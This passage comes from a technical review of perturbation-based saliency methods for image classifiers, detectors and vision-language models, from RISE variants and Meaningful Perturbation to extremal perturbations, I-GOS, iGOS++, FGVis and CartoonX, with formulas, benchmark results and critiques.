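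$$S_k(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[\,s \mid \lambda \text{ has colour } k\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,s \mid \lambda \text{ is visible}\,]$$

A negative value means that painting the pixel that colour lowers the score. If all five maps are negative at a pixel, the network probably relies on the shape or texture there. If only some are, it relies on the colour. In one test, a network misclassified a "priority road" sign as "no vehicles". The maps showed that red at the centre of the sign would have raised the "priority road" score, so the paper suggests that the missing colour, perhaps lost to overexposure, caused the error.

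The reported gains are large for traffic signs and small for ordinary photographs. On a version of the deletion score adapted to colour, MC-RISE scored 0.0204 against RISE's 0.0627 for signs with ResNet50, and 0.0980 against 0.1046 for ImageNet. But the adapted score favours MC-RISE by design, because it replaces each removed pixel with the colour that MC-RISE's maps identify as most damaging. MC-RISE also computes all five of its maps from one set of 8,000 masks. Each colour covers a given pixel in only about 800 of them, so each map should be noisier than a RISE map from the same number of runs. Flat patches of any colour also still look unnatural, the problem that generated fills are meant to solve.

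### Detectors and face recognition

RISE needs a single number to weight each mask. An object detector instead returns many boxes, each with class probabilities and often an "objectness" score for whether the box contains anything at all. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solve this with D-RISE. To explain a target detection $t$, they run the detector on each masked image and compare every proposed box $j$ with the target:

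$$w = \max_j \; \text{IoU}(L_t, L_j) \cdot \frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|} \cdot O_j$$

$L$ is the box, $P$ the list of class probabilities and $O$ the objectness. The middle factor, the cosine similarity, is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions. Because the score is a product, a proposal must match in both place and class to score high. The mask's weight is the score of the best match. For example, a proposal with an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.95 scores 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68.

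D-RISE can also produce a saliency map for an object the detector missed. For one such backpack, it highlighted the straps, which suggests that the network had picked up relevant evidence but lost the object at a later stage.

With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for the YOLOv3 detector and 170 for Faster R-CNN, although a single set of runs covers every detection in the image. On YOLOv3, the highest point of its saliency map fell inside the object's box in 96.6% of pointing-game cases, against 73.0% for plain gradients and 52.3% for Grad-CAM. Both were weak baselines because they explained only the class probability, and Grad-CAM's maps highlighted every similar object in the scene.

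A test with a planted clue is more convincing because the cause of the model's error is known in advance, which is rarely true of the photographs in the other tests. The team retrained YOLOv3 on images with a blue dot at one corner of every fire hydrant's box. When a dot placed elsewhere made the model detect a hydrant that wasn't there, the D-RISE map highlighted the dot.

Face recognition poses a similar problem, because the system compares two photographs and accepts them as the same person if their features are similar enough. Lu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps*, mask one photograph at a time and weight each mask by the cosine similarity between the two sets of features. Their method, S-RISE, uses 1,000 masks by default. It replaces the grid with soft round blobs (Gaussian kernels) of fixed size at random positions, which they introduced to simplify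 mask generation, not to reduce noise. S-RISE adds up the weighted masks without dividing by how often each pixel was visible, so uneven coverage directly affects the map.

The choice of weight is independent of the choice of masks and estimator. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) describes sliding windows, RISE's grids and MFPP's segments as alternative ways to perturb the image. *Explaining What Machines See*, a review by Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025), discusses D-RISE alongside other detector methods such as BODEM and D-CLOSE, and describes research on explaining detectors as still limited. Novello and colleagues applied HSIC to YOLOv4 on 1,000 COCO images, using 764 masks where D-RISE used 5,000. HSIC took 34 seconds per image, compared with 155 for D-RISE, and did better on insertion (0.658 against 0.634) but worse on deletion (0.088 against 0.074),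 the reverse of the pattern for classifiers.

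## How is a mask learned for one image, and why does the search find artefacts?

RISE and its successors run the classifier on many masked images and summarise the results. The alternative is to search for one mask with a specific effect, such as sharply lowering the class score while removing as little of the image as possible. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) proposed a method for this in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, now usually called Meaningful Perturbation. It finds the mask values by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to all of them in the direction that improves the result.

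A learned mask can take almost any shape, so nobody has to choose a patch size or a segmentation. It can also hide several regions together, which sliding occlusion can't do. The search takes 300 steps per image, against 8,000 runs for RISE on ResNet50, although each step needs a backward pass as well as a forward one. The backward pass computes the gradient of the score, which requires access to the network's internals. Unlike RISE, the method therefore doesn't work on a model that returns only its outputs, despite the paper's title.

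### Two objectives and three fills

The deletion objective asks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the class score. If $\Phi(x; m)$ is the image $x$ after masking and $s$ is the class score, the best mask is

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \|1 - m\|_1 + s(\Phi(x; m))$$

The term $\|1 - m\|_1$ adds up how much of each pixel is gone, so it measures the removed area, and $\lambda$ sets the price of removing it. The preservation objective asks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is gone:

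$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \|m\|_1 - s(\Phi(x; m))$$

Deletion and preservation masks can give different answers for the same prediction. If a cat detector needs only one ear, the best deletion mask hides both ears, while the best preservation mask keeps just one, because keeping the second adds area without raising the score. If the detector needs both ears, the best preservation mask keeps both and the best deletion mask hides only one. Real classifiers behave like the first detector on some images. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) shows a school bus image in which a small patch was enough for a confident prediction, yet removing that patch left the confidence high.

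Fong and Vedaldi mostly use deletion. They explain in *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”* that it gave better-looking maps because an image always contains some evidence to delete. A preservation mask may be unable to raise a low initial score without introducing artefacts.

They consider three ways of removing a pixel $u$:

$$[\Phi(x; m)](u) = \begin{cases} m(u)\,x(u) + (1 - m(u))\,\mu & \text{constant} \\ m(u)\,x(u) + (1 - m(u))\,\eta(u) & \text{noise} \\ \int g_{\sigma_0 (1 - m(u))}(v - u)\,x(v)\,dv & \text{blur} \end{cases}$$

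Here $\mu$ is an average colour, $\eta(u)$ is random noise drawn separately for each pixel, and $g_\sigma$ is a Gaussian of width $\sigma$. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Its width ranges from zero where the mask is 1, which leaves the pixel unchanged, to a maximum of $\sigma_0 = 10$ pixels where the mask is 0. The 2017 paper gives the width as $\sigma_0 m(u)$, but this would blur the pixels the mask should keep, which contradicts the other two cases. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) uses $1 - m(u)$ in place of $m(u)$.

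Blur is the default fill. It looks more natural than a grey patch but removes less information. Covert and colleagues point out that a blurred pixel still depends on the content it replaces, and that blurring fails to remove large, smooth objects such as mountains.

### Why a free mask finds artefacts

If every pixel has its own mask value, gradient descent on the deletion objective often returns a pattern that has little to do with the object. A little algebra shows why. With a constant fill, the masked image is

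$$\Phi(x; m) = x + (1 - m) \odot (\mu - x)$$

The mask therefore adds a small pattern to the original image. Adversarial examples work in the same way: an attacker adds a faint pattern, often invisible to people, that makes a network misclassify a picture. For small changes the score is approximately linear, and the deletion objective becomes

$$s(x) + \sum_u (1 - m(u))\,\big(\lambda + d(u)\big)$$

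where $d(u)$ is the change in the score, at the current rate, from fully removing pixel $u$. To lower this sum, the search removes every pixel for which $d(u)$ is below $-\lambda$, whatever that pixel depicts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fully greying any one of 25,000 pixels, about half of a 224×224 image, would lower the score by 0.0008. Fading all of them by just 5% would then lower the score by 25,000 × 0.05 × 0.0008 = 1, which is enough to destroy any prediction. In the area term, this is equivalent to removing only 1,250 pixels, or 2.5% of the image, so a penalty on area can't prevent such patterns.

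Fong and Vedaldi show two examples with GoogLeNet, an early version of Google's Inception network. For a photograph of a cup of espresso, the search produced a mask with fine swirls along the rim of the cup, and the probability of "espresso" fell from 0.9964 to 0.0000. For a photograph of a maypole, it produced a mask that made sharp marks in the sky rather than deleting the pole, and the probability of "maypole" fell from 0.9568 to 0.0000. Both masks score very well on the deletion objective, but neither shows what the network normally relies on. Dabkowski and Gal report the same problem and give an example in which a barely visible mask stopped a classifier from recognising a tabby cat.

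Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how often an unconstrained mask can produce a class that is not in the photograph. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network classified with at least 99.5% confidence and, for each one, chose the class with the lowest predicted probability. Starting from a blank grey image, they searched for a mask that would reveal enough of the photograph to produce that class. The photograph contains no such object, so the correct mask would reveal nothing. On all four networks tested, the search produced the chosen class for every image. In one case, the network classified a masked photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, as a limousine with a probability of 1.

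The test made artefacts as easy to find as possible by using no area penalty and giving each pixel a separate mask value for each colour channel. It shows that an unrestricted search can find "evidence" for a class that isn't in the image, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary maps contain artefacts. Wagner and colleagues' defence blocks any update that would activate a unit in the network more strongly than the original photograph does. It cut the success rate to 0.2% on VGG16 and to zero on the other three networks.

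### Four remedies

Fong and Vedaldi instead restrict the mask and the fill, so that harmful patterns are difficult or impossible to form.

**Random jitter.** At each step, the method shifts the image by up to a few pixels relative to the mask, and the search minimises the average score over these shifts. This prevents masks that work only in one exact position. In the formula above, jitter averages $d(u)$ over neighbouring pixels, so if removing one pixel lowers the score and removing the next one raises it, the two effects cancel out. But removing part of an ear still lowers the score after a shift of three pixels.

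The search adjusts a coarse 28×28 mask, which the method enlarges eightfold and blurs with a Gaussian of width 5. This reduces the number of unknowns from 50,176 to 784. The mask values of all the pixels under one cell change more or less together, so the mask can't form patterns at the scale of single pixels. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes adversarial masks as an especially severe problem at high resolution, because a search with more unknowns has more ways to find them.

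The objective also includes a **total-variation penalty** on differences between neighbouring cells, because even a 28×28 grid can hold a checkerboard or a scatter of dots. With the published settings, the penalty for each difference is its cube times 0.01. One removed cell in an otherwise untouched mask differs by 1 from each of its four neighbours, which adds 0.04 to the objective, 400 times what the area term adds for that cell. Twenty isolated cells add 0.8, about as much as destroying a confident prediction could subtract. A solid block of 5×5 cells adds only 0.2, because it has just 20 outer edges. Cubing the differences also reduces the penalty for soft edges, so a change from 1 to 0 spread over four equal steps adds a sixteenth as much as a single jump.

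Filling a region with a constant colour or noise can create sharp contrasts that weren't in the photograph, such as the marks in the maypole's sky. A blur fill mostly removes detail, so it is harder to use for drawing new shapes. It also avoids the grey or black border around a removed region, which a network may treat as a feature.

The complete objective is

$$\min_m \; \lambda_1 \|1 - m\|_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\, s(\Phi(x(\cdot - \tau); M)) \,\big]$$

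where $\nabla m(u)$ contains the differences between cell $u$ and its neighbours, $\tau$ is the random shift, and $M$ is the enlarged and blurred version of $m$. The default settings are $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$, $\lambda_2 = 10^{-2}$ and $\beta = 3$, with 300 steps of Adam, a common form of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.1.

The result also depends on the starting mask. Fong and Vedaldi tried random and uniform masks, but got the best results from a disc in the centre of the image. They chose the smallest disc that produced at least 99% of the score drop caused by blurring the entire image, and softened its edge to avoid triggering artefacts. This may help because slightly blurring one of the cat's ears doesn't change the cat score while both are visible, so the gradient gives the search no direction. If the disc hides both ears, the area term can gradually uncover everything that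 doesn't restore the cat score.

With these settings, the method learned a blur mask for a photograph of a flute that lowered the flute's probability from 0.9973 to 0.0007. Fong and Vedaldi didn't test the remedies one at a time, so their paper doesn't show how much each contributes. The two default penalty weights don't prevent artefacts on their own, though, because they learned the faulty maypole mask with the same weights and a constant fill.

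### The original experiments

Fong and Vedaldi first checked whether their masks still work when altered. For 5,000 ImageNet images, they blurred each mask further, converted it to on/off values at a range of thresholds, and applied the result with all three fills. The scores fell quickly as the masks grew, including with constant colour and noise, which the search hadn't used. This is good evidence that the masks don't depend on fine-grained artefacts, which would be unlikely to survive the blurring and thresholding. It is weaker evidence that the masks cover the right places, because grey patches and noise can lower a score wherever they fall, and the test didn't compare the masks with random regions of the same size.

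Their deletion test measured how small a region could be blurred and still suppress the class. They drew the tightest box around the salient part of each map, blurred everything inside it, and recorded the smallest box that achieved a given drop in the class score. The learned masks gave the smallest boxes on average for drops of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%. However, only the learned masks were optimised to suppress GoogLeNet's output by blurring, which is what the test measured.

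To test localisation, they fitted boxes to the maps for about 50,000 ImageNet images and compared these with boxes drawn by people. They used three thresholds for each map: a fraction of its maximum value, a share of its total saliency ("energy"), and a multiple of its mean. The table gives the error rates. Excitation backprop traces the class score back through the network's layers.

| Method | Cut by value | Cut by energy | Cut by mean |
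|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 46.0% | 43.9% | 41.7% |
| Excitation backprop | 46.1% | 38.7% | 39.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1% | 48.0% | 47.5% |
| Sliding occlusion | 51.2% | 49.4% | 48.6% |
| Learned mask, tuned for this test | 44.0% | 43.1% | 43.2% |
| Learned mask, default settings | 48.4% | 46.1% | 46.0% |

The learned mask beats sliding occlusion in every column. It ranks first in the "value" column only with special settings, where the search suppressed the network's top five classes together and used an area weight ten times the default. Fong and Vedaldi report the default results only in their supplement, where the learned mask falls behind plain gradients, excitation backprop and Grad-CAM on the same measure.

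The learned mask did worse in the pointing game. On about 20,000 COCO images, it scored 37.5%, barely ahead of plain gradients at 36.4% and well behind sliding occlusion at 44.5%. The contrastive form of excitation backprop scored highest, at 51.0%. Fong and Vedaldi hadn't expected their method to do well here, since a minimal mask may cover something other than the object. But they also slid a soft-edged, blurred circle across the image and scored 45.4%, so the blur fill can't explain the learned mask's low score. They noticed that the learned mask did badly on very small objects and attributed this to the area and smoothness penalties.

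Two examples show how a learned mask can reveal an unexpected association. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon but not the jar of sauce. Removing the jar by hand lowered the label's probability from 0.610 to 0.351, while removing the spoon lowered it to 0.015. A look through some of ImageNet's "chocolate sauce" pictures suggested that they contain more spoons than jars. In the other example, contrastive excitation backprop highlighted the rear bumper of a pickup truck, but covering the bumper raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850. Covering the area chosen by the learned mask lowered it to 0.018. These checks are convincing because they don't depend on the exact shape of the mask, although two pictures can't show how often the method finds a real association.

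In a larger test of which parts of an animal matter, Fong and Vedaldi took 3,558 images from 76 classes with marked eyes and feet, and averaged the mask in a small window around each mark. A low value means that the mask removed more. Eyes were more salient than feet in all 76 classes, but the gap varied widely. The average mask value at the feet was 3.82 times the value at the eyes for tigers and 1.07 times for bison.

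They also ran the method on adversarial images. The masks looked visibly different from those for clean photographs, and a second network trained on the masks could distinguish the two with 93.6% accuracy. When they applied the masks to 5,000 adversarial images, the network's original prediction returned to first place in 40.6% of cases. Blurring weakens fine noise anywhere, and they don't say how often blurring a different region would have worked as well, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the masks had found the part of the adversarial pattern that changed the prediction.

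### What the remedies cost

The objective adds an area, a measure of roughness and a probability. These have different units, so no principle fixes their weights, and someone has to choose them by looking at the results. Fong and colleagues made this criticism themselves in 2019, writing that the terms "are not commensurate" and that different weights give different masks with no clear way to compare them. They replaced the area penalty with a fixed area.

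The weights also have to change with the application. When Fong and Vedaldi applied 6×6 masks to an inner layer, they raised the area weight to a hundred times the default and cut the smoothness weight to a tenth. The smaller number of cells accounts for a factor of only about 22 in that hundredfold increase. In *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models*, Kang, Jung and Lee (2019) used a 28×28 mask for the related task of finding pixels whose removal raises a score, with weights of 3.0 for area and 1.7 for smoothness. With only these two penalties, they got a different mask each time they ran the search. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022), a review, still lists the choice of weights and the risk of artefacts as the method's two drawbacks.

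Some masks are poor even with well-chosen weights. Fong and Vedaldi's supplement shows masks for a vestment and a passenger car that cover only a small part of the object, and one for a picket fence that highlights the grass. In a few other cases, numerical instability prevented the search from converging.

The smoothness that keeps out artefacts can also exclude real evidence. A Gaussian of width 5 is about 12 pixels across at half its height, so a mask can't remove a three-pixel wire without blurring its surroundings. The total-variation penalty also discourages thin shapes. Under the default settings, the penalty for completely removing a line one cell wide across the whole picture is 0.56, nearly three times that for the solid 5×5 block, although the two have almost the same area. Removing the line at half strength reduces the penalty to 0.07. The search will therefore tend to show a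 thin object as a faint or widened streak, or leave it out, even if the classifier relies on it. Wagner and colleagues consider this a particular problem in medicine, where details as fine as a haemorrhage in a capillary can decide the classification.

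## Which changes made learned masks more stable?

A learned mask depends not only on the picture and the classifier but also on settings that the researcher chooses, such as the width of the blur and the number of search steps. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much these settings affect the mask. They took 1,735 ImageNet photographs that four classifiers all labelled correctly and made Meaningful Perturbation masks for each one, changing one setting at a time. Two of the classifiers were the standard GoogLeNet and ResNet50, and the other two were "robust" versions of the same networks, trained on adversarial images to ignore small changes in the pixels.

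Fong and Vedaldi's search starts from a disc in the centre of the image. Bansal and colleagues point out that this favours photographs with a centred object, and that in practice people often start from random values. With five random starts, the ResNet50 masks for the same photograph had an average structural similarity of 0.72, on a scale where identical masks score 1. Scores on the localisation test also varied between starts, with an average standard deviation of 0.19 per photograph. Each map either passes or fails that test, so a spread of that size across five starts means the result depended on the starting mask for roughly four photographs in ten.

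Averages over the whole dataset hide this because the differences between photographs cancel out, so the mean insertion score hardly changes with the random seed. It varied 16.6 times as much with the width of the blur as with the seed, and 74 times as much with the number of steps. The second figure probably overstates the effect, since one of the searches stopped after only 10 steps. But long searches don't always produce a stable mask either. For a photograph of a studio couch, the ResNet50 mask looked stable after 209 steps, noisy after 289, stable after 379 and noisy again after 449.

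On the robust ResNet50, masks learned from different random starts had an average similarity of 0.95, and the mask search for the couch converged in about 10 steps. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from the standard classifier's sensitivity to fine pixel patterns. But switching to a robust classifier doesn't help explain the standard one, and the robust ResNet50 was much less accurate on ImageNet (56% against 76%). Later methods changed the mask search instead of the classifier.

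### Fixing the area

Fong and colleagues removed the need to balance the mask's area against its effect. The user sets the area as a fraction $a$ of the image, and the search looks for the mask of that area that keeps the class score as high as possible:

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\ \|m\|_1 = a n} s(\Phi(x; m))$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixels, $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of smooth masks, and $s$ is the class score before the network converts it into a probability. The fill is a blur, as in Meaningful Perturbation. This formula is the preservation objective with the area fixed, but the method can also use deletion, or a hybrid that maximises the score inside the mask minus the score outside it.

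Gradient descent can't easily satisfy an exact condition on area, so the method turns it into a penalty. It sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with a list $r_a$ that has the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones:

$$R_a(m) = \|\mathrm{vecsort}(m) - r_a\|^2$$

For example, suppose a mask has four values, 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and the chosen area is one half. The sorted values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the target is 0, 0, 1, 1. The penalty is $0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22$. A mask with all four values at 0.5 has the right total area, but its penalty is 1, so the penalty also pushes the values towards 0 or 1. Targets are assigned by rank rather than by pixel, so if optimizing the class score raises the 0.2 above the 0.6, those two pixels swap targets.

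The penalty still has a weight, which starts at 300 and doubles twice. Unlike the weights in Meaningful Perturbation, its exact value should matter little once it is large enough to keep the mask's area at its target.

Smoothing the mask with ordinary convolution, the usual method, would conflict with this penalty. Convolution replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. For example, if a row of mask values is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and the kernel weights are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, convolution divides the weights by their total and returns 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0. The pixel that should be fully visible is now half removed. The mask stays grey wherever its regions are small, and the area penalty can't push it to 0 and 1.

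Fong and colleagues replace the average with a maximum, an operation they call max-convolution:

$$m(u) = \max_v\, k(u - v)\,\bar{m}(v)$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the mask before smoothing and $k$ is a kernel that equals 1 at its centre. The same row now becomes 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0. They prove that a value of 1 always stays at 1, and that the smoothed mask never changes more steeply than the kernel does. A true maximum would pass the gradient to only one pixel at a time, so in practice they use a weighted average in which the largest values dominate.

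To choose the area, they repeat the search at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image and take the smallest one that reaches a required score $s_0$:

$$a^* = \min\{a : s(\Phi(x; m_a)) \geq s_0\}$$

The mask at $a^*$ is the **extremal perturbation**. If $s_0$ is the score of the untouched image, as in the paper's experiments, this mask marks the smallest region that is enough to match that score, and any smaller smooth mask should score lower. Gradient descent can miss the best mask, so $a^*$ may be too large. The method also tries only six areas, so if 21% of an image were enough, it would report 40%.

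The sweep also shows which parts of an object matter most to the network's output. At 5% area, the masks kept a banjo's fret board and an elephant's tusk, and larger masks covered more of the object. But fixing the area doesn't guarantee a unique answer. For the cat detector that needs only one ear, an ear-sized mask over either ear is equally good, and the search will return one of the two.

### The evidence for extremal perturbations

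For the pointing game, Fong and colleagues added up masks of four different areas and blurred the total to get a single highest point. They ran all the methods in the same codebase.

| Method | VOC07, VGG16 | VOC07, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6% | 69.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| RISE | 86.9% | 86.4% | 50.8% | 54.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 90.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% |
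| c-MWP | 79.9% | 90.7% | 49.7% | 58.5% |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0% | 88.9% | 51.5% | 56.5% |

Extremal perturbations beat RISE by at most 2.5 points in every column except the harder VOC07 images with ResNet50, where the two are level (RISE scores 78.8%, extremal perturbations 78.7%). They come first only on VOC07 with VGG16. Pointing at the centre of every VOC07 image scores nearly 70%, so the differences between good methods are small compared with the score available without any saliency method. The table leaves out Meaningful Perturbation, the method that extremal perturbations were meant to improve. Fong and colleagues say only that it was not competitive in the pointing game, and note that its published results were for a different network, GoogLeNet. The new masks do look tidier on their example images.

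They also tested whether the score rises steadily as the mask grows. It did for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, and they conclude that networks mostly add up evidence in a consistent order. The test is easier to pass than it sounds because it compares only areas smaller than $a^*$. With the six areas above, if an image's $a^*$ is 20%, the test compares only the 5% and 10% masks. An image whose $a^*$ is 10% or less passes automatically because there is nothing to compare.

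Adebayo and colleagues proposed another check, which replaces the network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the network has learned. The extremal masks, made with the hybrid objective, changed visibly as the weights became random. That rules out a serious fault of some gradient-based methods. However, the evidence is a set of pictures without a measurement, and a method that returned a random map every time would also pass.

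Fong and colleagues say that their changes "remove all tunable hyper-parameters from the optimization problem". This is true of the weights that traded area against smoothness and score. Several other choices remain:

- the width and shape of the smoothing kernel
- the strength of the blur
- the list of areas and the required score
- the objective (preservation, deletion or the hybrid)
- the number of steps, which is 1,600 for images

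The paper changes some of these settings between experiments. Its pointing game experiments use areas of 2.5% to 20% on VOC07 and 1.8% to 10% on COCO, because COCO's objects are smaller. Its experiments on the channels of an inner layer use 300 steps and a different schedule for the area weight.

An area of 10% is easier to interpret than a penalty weight of $10^{-4}$, and two masks of equal area are easy to compare. The kernel is more of a concern because its width sets the finest detail a mask can show, as the smoothness penalty did before. Bansal and colleagues' study didn't include extremal perturbations, so it doesn't show whether they vary less than Meaningful Perturbation when the blur changes or the search stops early.

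### Looking further ahead in the search

Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, kept the penalties of Meaningful Perturbation and improved the search. The ordinary gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change in the mask, and this can lead the search to a poor solution from which no small step is an improvement. But the search isn't entirely blind, because removing the whole image is known to bring the score close to its minimum. Their method, I-GOS, therefore averages the gradient over a series of masks between the current one and complete removal:

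$$\nabla^{IG} s(m) = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{k=1}^{S} \frac{\partial\, s\big(\Phi(x; \tfrac{k}{S} m)\big)}{\partial m}$$

where $S$ is usually 20.

The example of the two-eared cat shows why this can help. The ordinary gradient is zero while both ears are visible. The averaged gradient also includes masks in which both ears have largely faded, where fading either one further lowers the score, so it can lead the search to remove both together.

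I-GOS also chooses the length of each step by trying a long one and shortening it until the objective falls enough. It needed 13 steps on average, against a maximum of 500 for the older method in the same tests. With 28×28 masks on ResNet50, I-GOS took 5.7 seconds per image and Meaningful Perturbation took 14.7. RISE, which makes its maps at full resolution, took 61.8 seconds.

The value of the objective is the most direct evidence that the search improved. Qi and colleagues ran both methods on VGG19 with three pairs of penalty weights, each pair ten times as large as the one before. I-GOS reached a lower value every time, for example 0.224 against 0.335 with the smallest weights. Its average insertion score changed only from 0.542 to 0.570 over this hundredfold range, which suggests that the weights may not need careful tuning. However, Qi and colleagues kept the ratio of the two weights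 fixed, and Bansal and colleagues' results show that individual maps can change greatly even when the average stays steady.

On 5,000 ImageNet images with ResNet50, I-GOS also had better deletion and insertion scores than Meaningful Perturbation at all five mask sizes. At 28×28, I-GOS scored 0.106 on deletion and 0.599 on insertion, while Meaningful Perturbation scored 0.115 and 0.556. In the pointing game with VGG16, I-GOS scored higher than Meaningful Perturbation but lower than RISE.

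Fong and Vedaldi had added their defences against artefacts all together. Qi and colleagues removed parts of I-GOS one at a time, on VGG19:

| Version | 224×224 deletion (low is good) | 224×224 insertion (high is good) | 28×28 deletion | 28×28 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete I-GOS | 0.0336 | 0.5246 | 0.0899 | 0.5701 |
| No total-variation penalty | 0.0308 | 0.3712 | 0.0841 | 0.5181 |
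| No added noise | 0.0559 | 0.4194 | 0.0872 | 0.5634 |
| Fixed step length | 0.0393 | 0.5024 | 0.0906 | 0.5403 |

Without the total-variation penalty, the deletion score improves slightly while the insertion score falls sharply at full resolution. This would be expected from an artefact, since the mask destroys the prediction but the pixels it selects don't restore it. I-GOS also adds noise to the image at each point along the path. This makes a large difference at 224×224 and almost none at 28×28, where the coarse mask already excludes fine patterns. In a photograph of a daddy longlegs, the mask made with noise revealed the entire legs. The mask made without noise gave a worse insertion score, perhaps because breaking each leg somewhere was enough to lower the classifier's confidence.

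Qi and colleagues found that I-GOS usually works badly when the classifier gives the class a probability below 0.01 or is wrong, and wrong predictions are often the ones people most want to explain.

### Optimising deletion and insertion together

Khorram, Lawson and Li's successor to I-GOS, iGOS++, adds the insertion test to the objective. It learns one mask $m_d$ for deletion and another $m_i$ for insertion, and multiplies them to get the final mask $m$:

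$$\min_{m_d,\, m_i}\; s(\Phi(x; m_d)) - s(\Phi(x; 1 - m_i)) + s(\Phi(x; m)) - s(\Phi(x; 1 - m)) + g(m)$$

where $g$ contains the penalties on area and roughness. The region that the mask removes must now do two things: its absence has to lower the score, and its presence in an otherwise blurred image has to raise it. A pattern that only disrupts the network would fail the second requirement.

*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a review by the group that developed I-GOS and iGOS++, reports that iGOS++ raised the insertion score from 59% to 72% at 28×28 and 224×224, compared with I-GOS and earlier methods. A gain is expected because the search optimises what the score measures. For the same reason, the insertion score is no longer an independent check for artefacts, as it was for I-GOS.

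The same review gives a more persuasive medical example. For a network trained on more than 10,000 X-rays to detect COVID-19, iGOS++ maps sometimes highlighted printed characters on the image, while Grad-CAM's coarse maps highlighted only the general chest area.

Researchers have since used iGOS++ on models that answer questions about pictures in free text. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, first had to find a substitute for the class score. An answer consists of many tokens (words or parts of words), and most of them follow from grammar or from the tokens before them. Once a model has written "Leon", for example, the rest of "Leonardo da Vinci" hardly depends on the painting. They therefore compare each token's probability given the real image with its probability given a fully blurred one:

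$$\text{LLR}_t = \log P(a_t \mid \text{image}) - \log P(a_t \mid \text{blurred image})$$

where both probabilities also take the question and the earlier tokens into account. The score is the summed log-probability of the tokens whose ratio exceeds a threshold, leaving out the first token of the answer.

The two-mask version was slow, so they also simplified the search to use a single mask for both deletion and insertion. An extra penalty on the mask makes the early steps easier and fades as the search proceeds. These changes cut the time per map from 19.1 seconds to 7.4, but the scores were slightly worse on two of the three sets of questions. On MMStar, for example, LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.292 on deletion and 0.953 on insertion with one mask, and 0.279 and 0.965 with two. Both versions did much better than Grad-CAM, which scored 0.689 and 0.372.

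These results cover only the questions for which the image clearly mattered to every model tested, 34% to 47% of each of the three sets. For the rest, a saliency map would have shown little. Xing and colleagues also found correct answers whose maps highlighted irrelevant regions. The model may have relied on a shortcut, or the search may have gone wrong, but the map alone isn't enough to tell which.

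### Blocking new evidence

A masked picture can score higher than the original. In one of Fong and colleagues' examples, a region covering about 15% of a photograph scored higher for "porcupine" than the whole photograph did. The hidden surroundings may have contained evidence against a porcupine, or the mask and the blur may have created evidence for one.

Wagner and colleagues' method, FGVis (fine-grained visual explanations), is designed to rule out the second possibility by capping each unit's activation at its value on the original photograph. Suppose a unit has an activation of 2.0 on both the original and the current masked image. If the next update to the mask would raise it to 2.5, FGVis sets the gradient through that unit to zero, so the unit can't contribute to the update. Gradients that weaken the unit still pass through. The search can therefore remove evidence or restore what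 was there, but it is much less able to create new evidence.

With this defence, the mask doesn't need to be smooth, so it can have a separate value for each pixel and show details that a coarse or blurred mask would miss. Wagner and colleagues stress that the defence has no settings to tune. They tested it with classes that weren't in the photographs. Because the right answer was known, this test is stronger support than the other methods in this section have.

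However, the limits apply to each unit separately, so a masked image can still produce a combination of normal activations that no real photograph would.

*HyenaPixel* (2024), a paper on a convolutional image network, used FGVis but added safeguards by normalising the gradient, keeping the mask values between 0 and 1, and adding noise to the input. The full procedure can therefore still involve choices, even if the defence itself doesn't. The maps for transformers were smoother and denser than those for ordinary convolutional networks. Networks with attention also highlighted areas with little detail, such as the roof of a house.

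### Masking patterns instead of pixels

A smooth mask can't separate a thin object from what lies directly behind it. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, avoided this problem by masking wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. Their method, CartoonX, rewrites the image as a sum of wavelets, which are small wave-like patterns of different sizes, positions and directions. Each wavelet's coefficient measures how much of it the image contains. The mask multiplies these coefficients, and a penalty pushes it to keep as few of them as possible.

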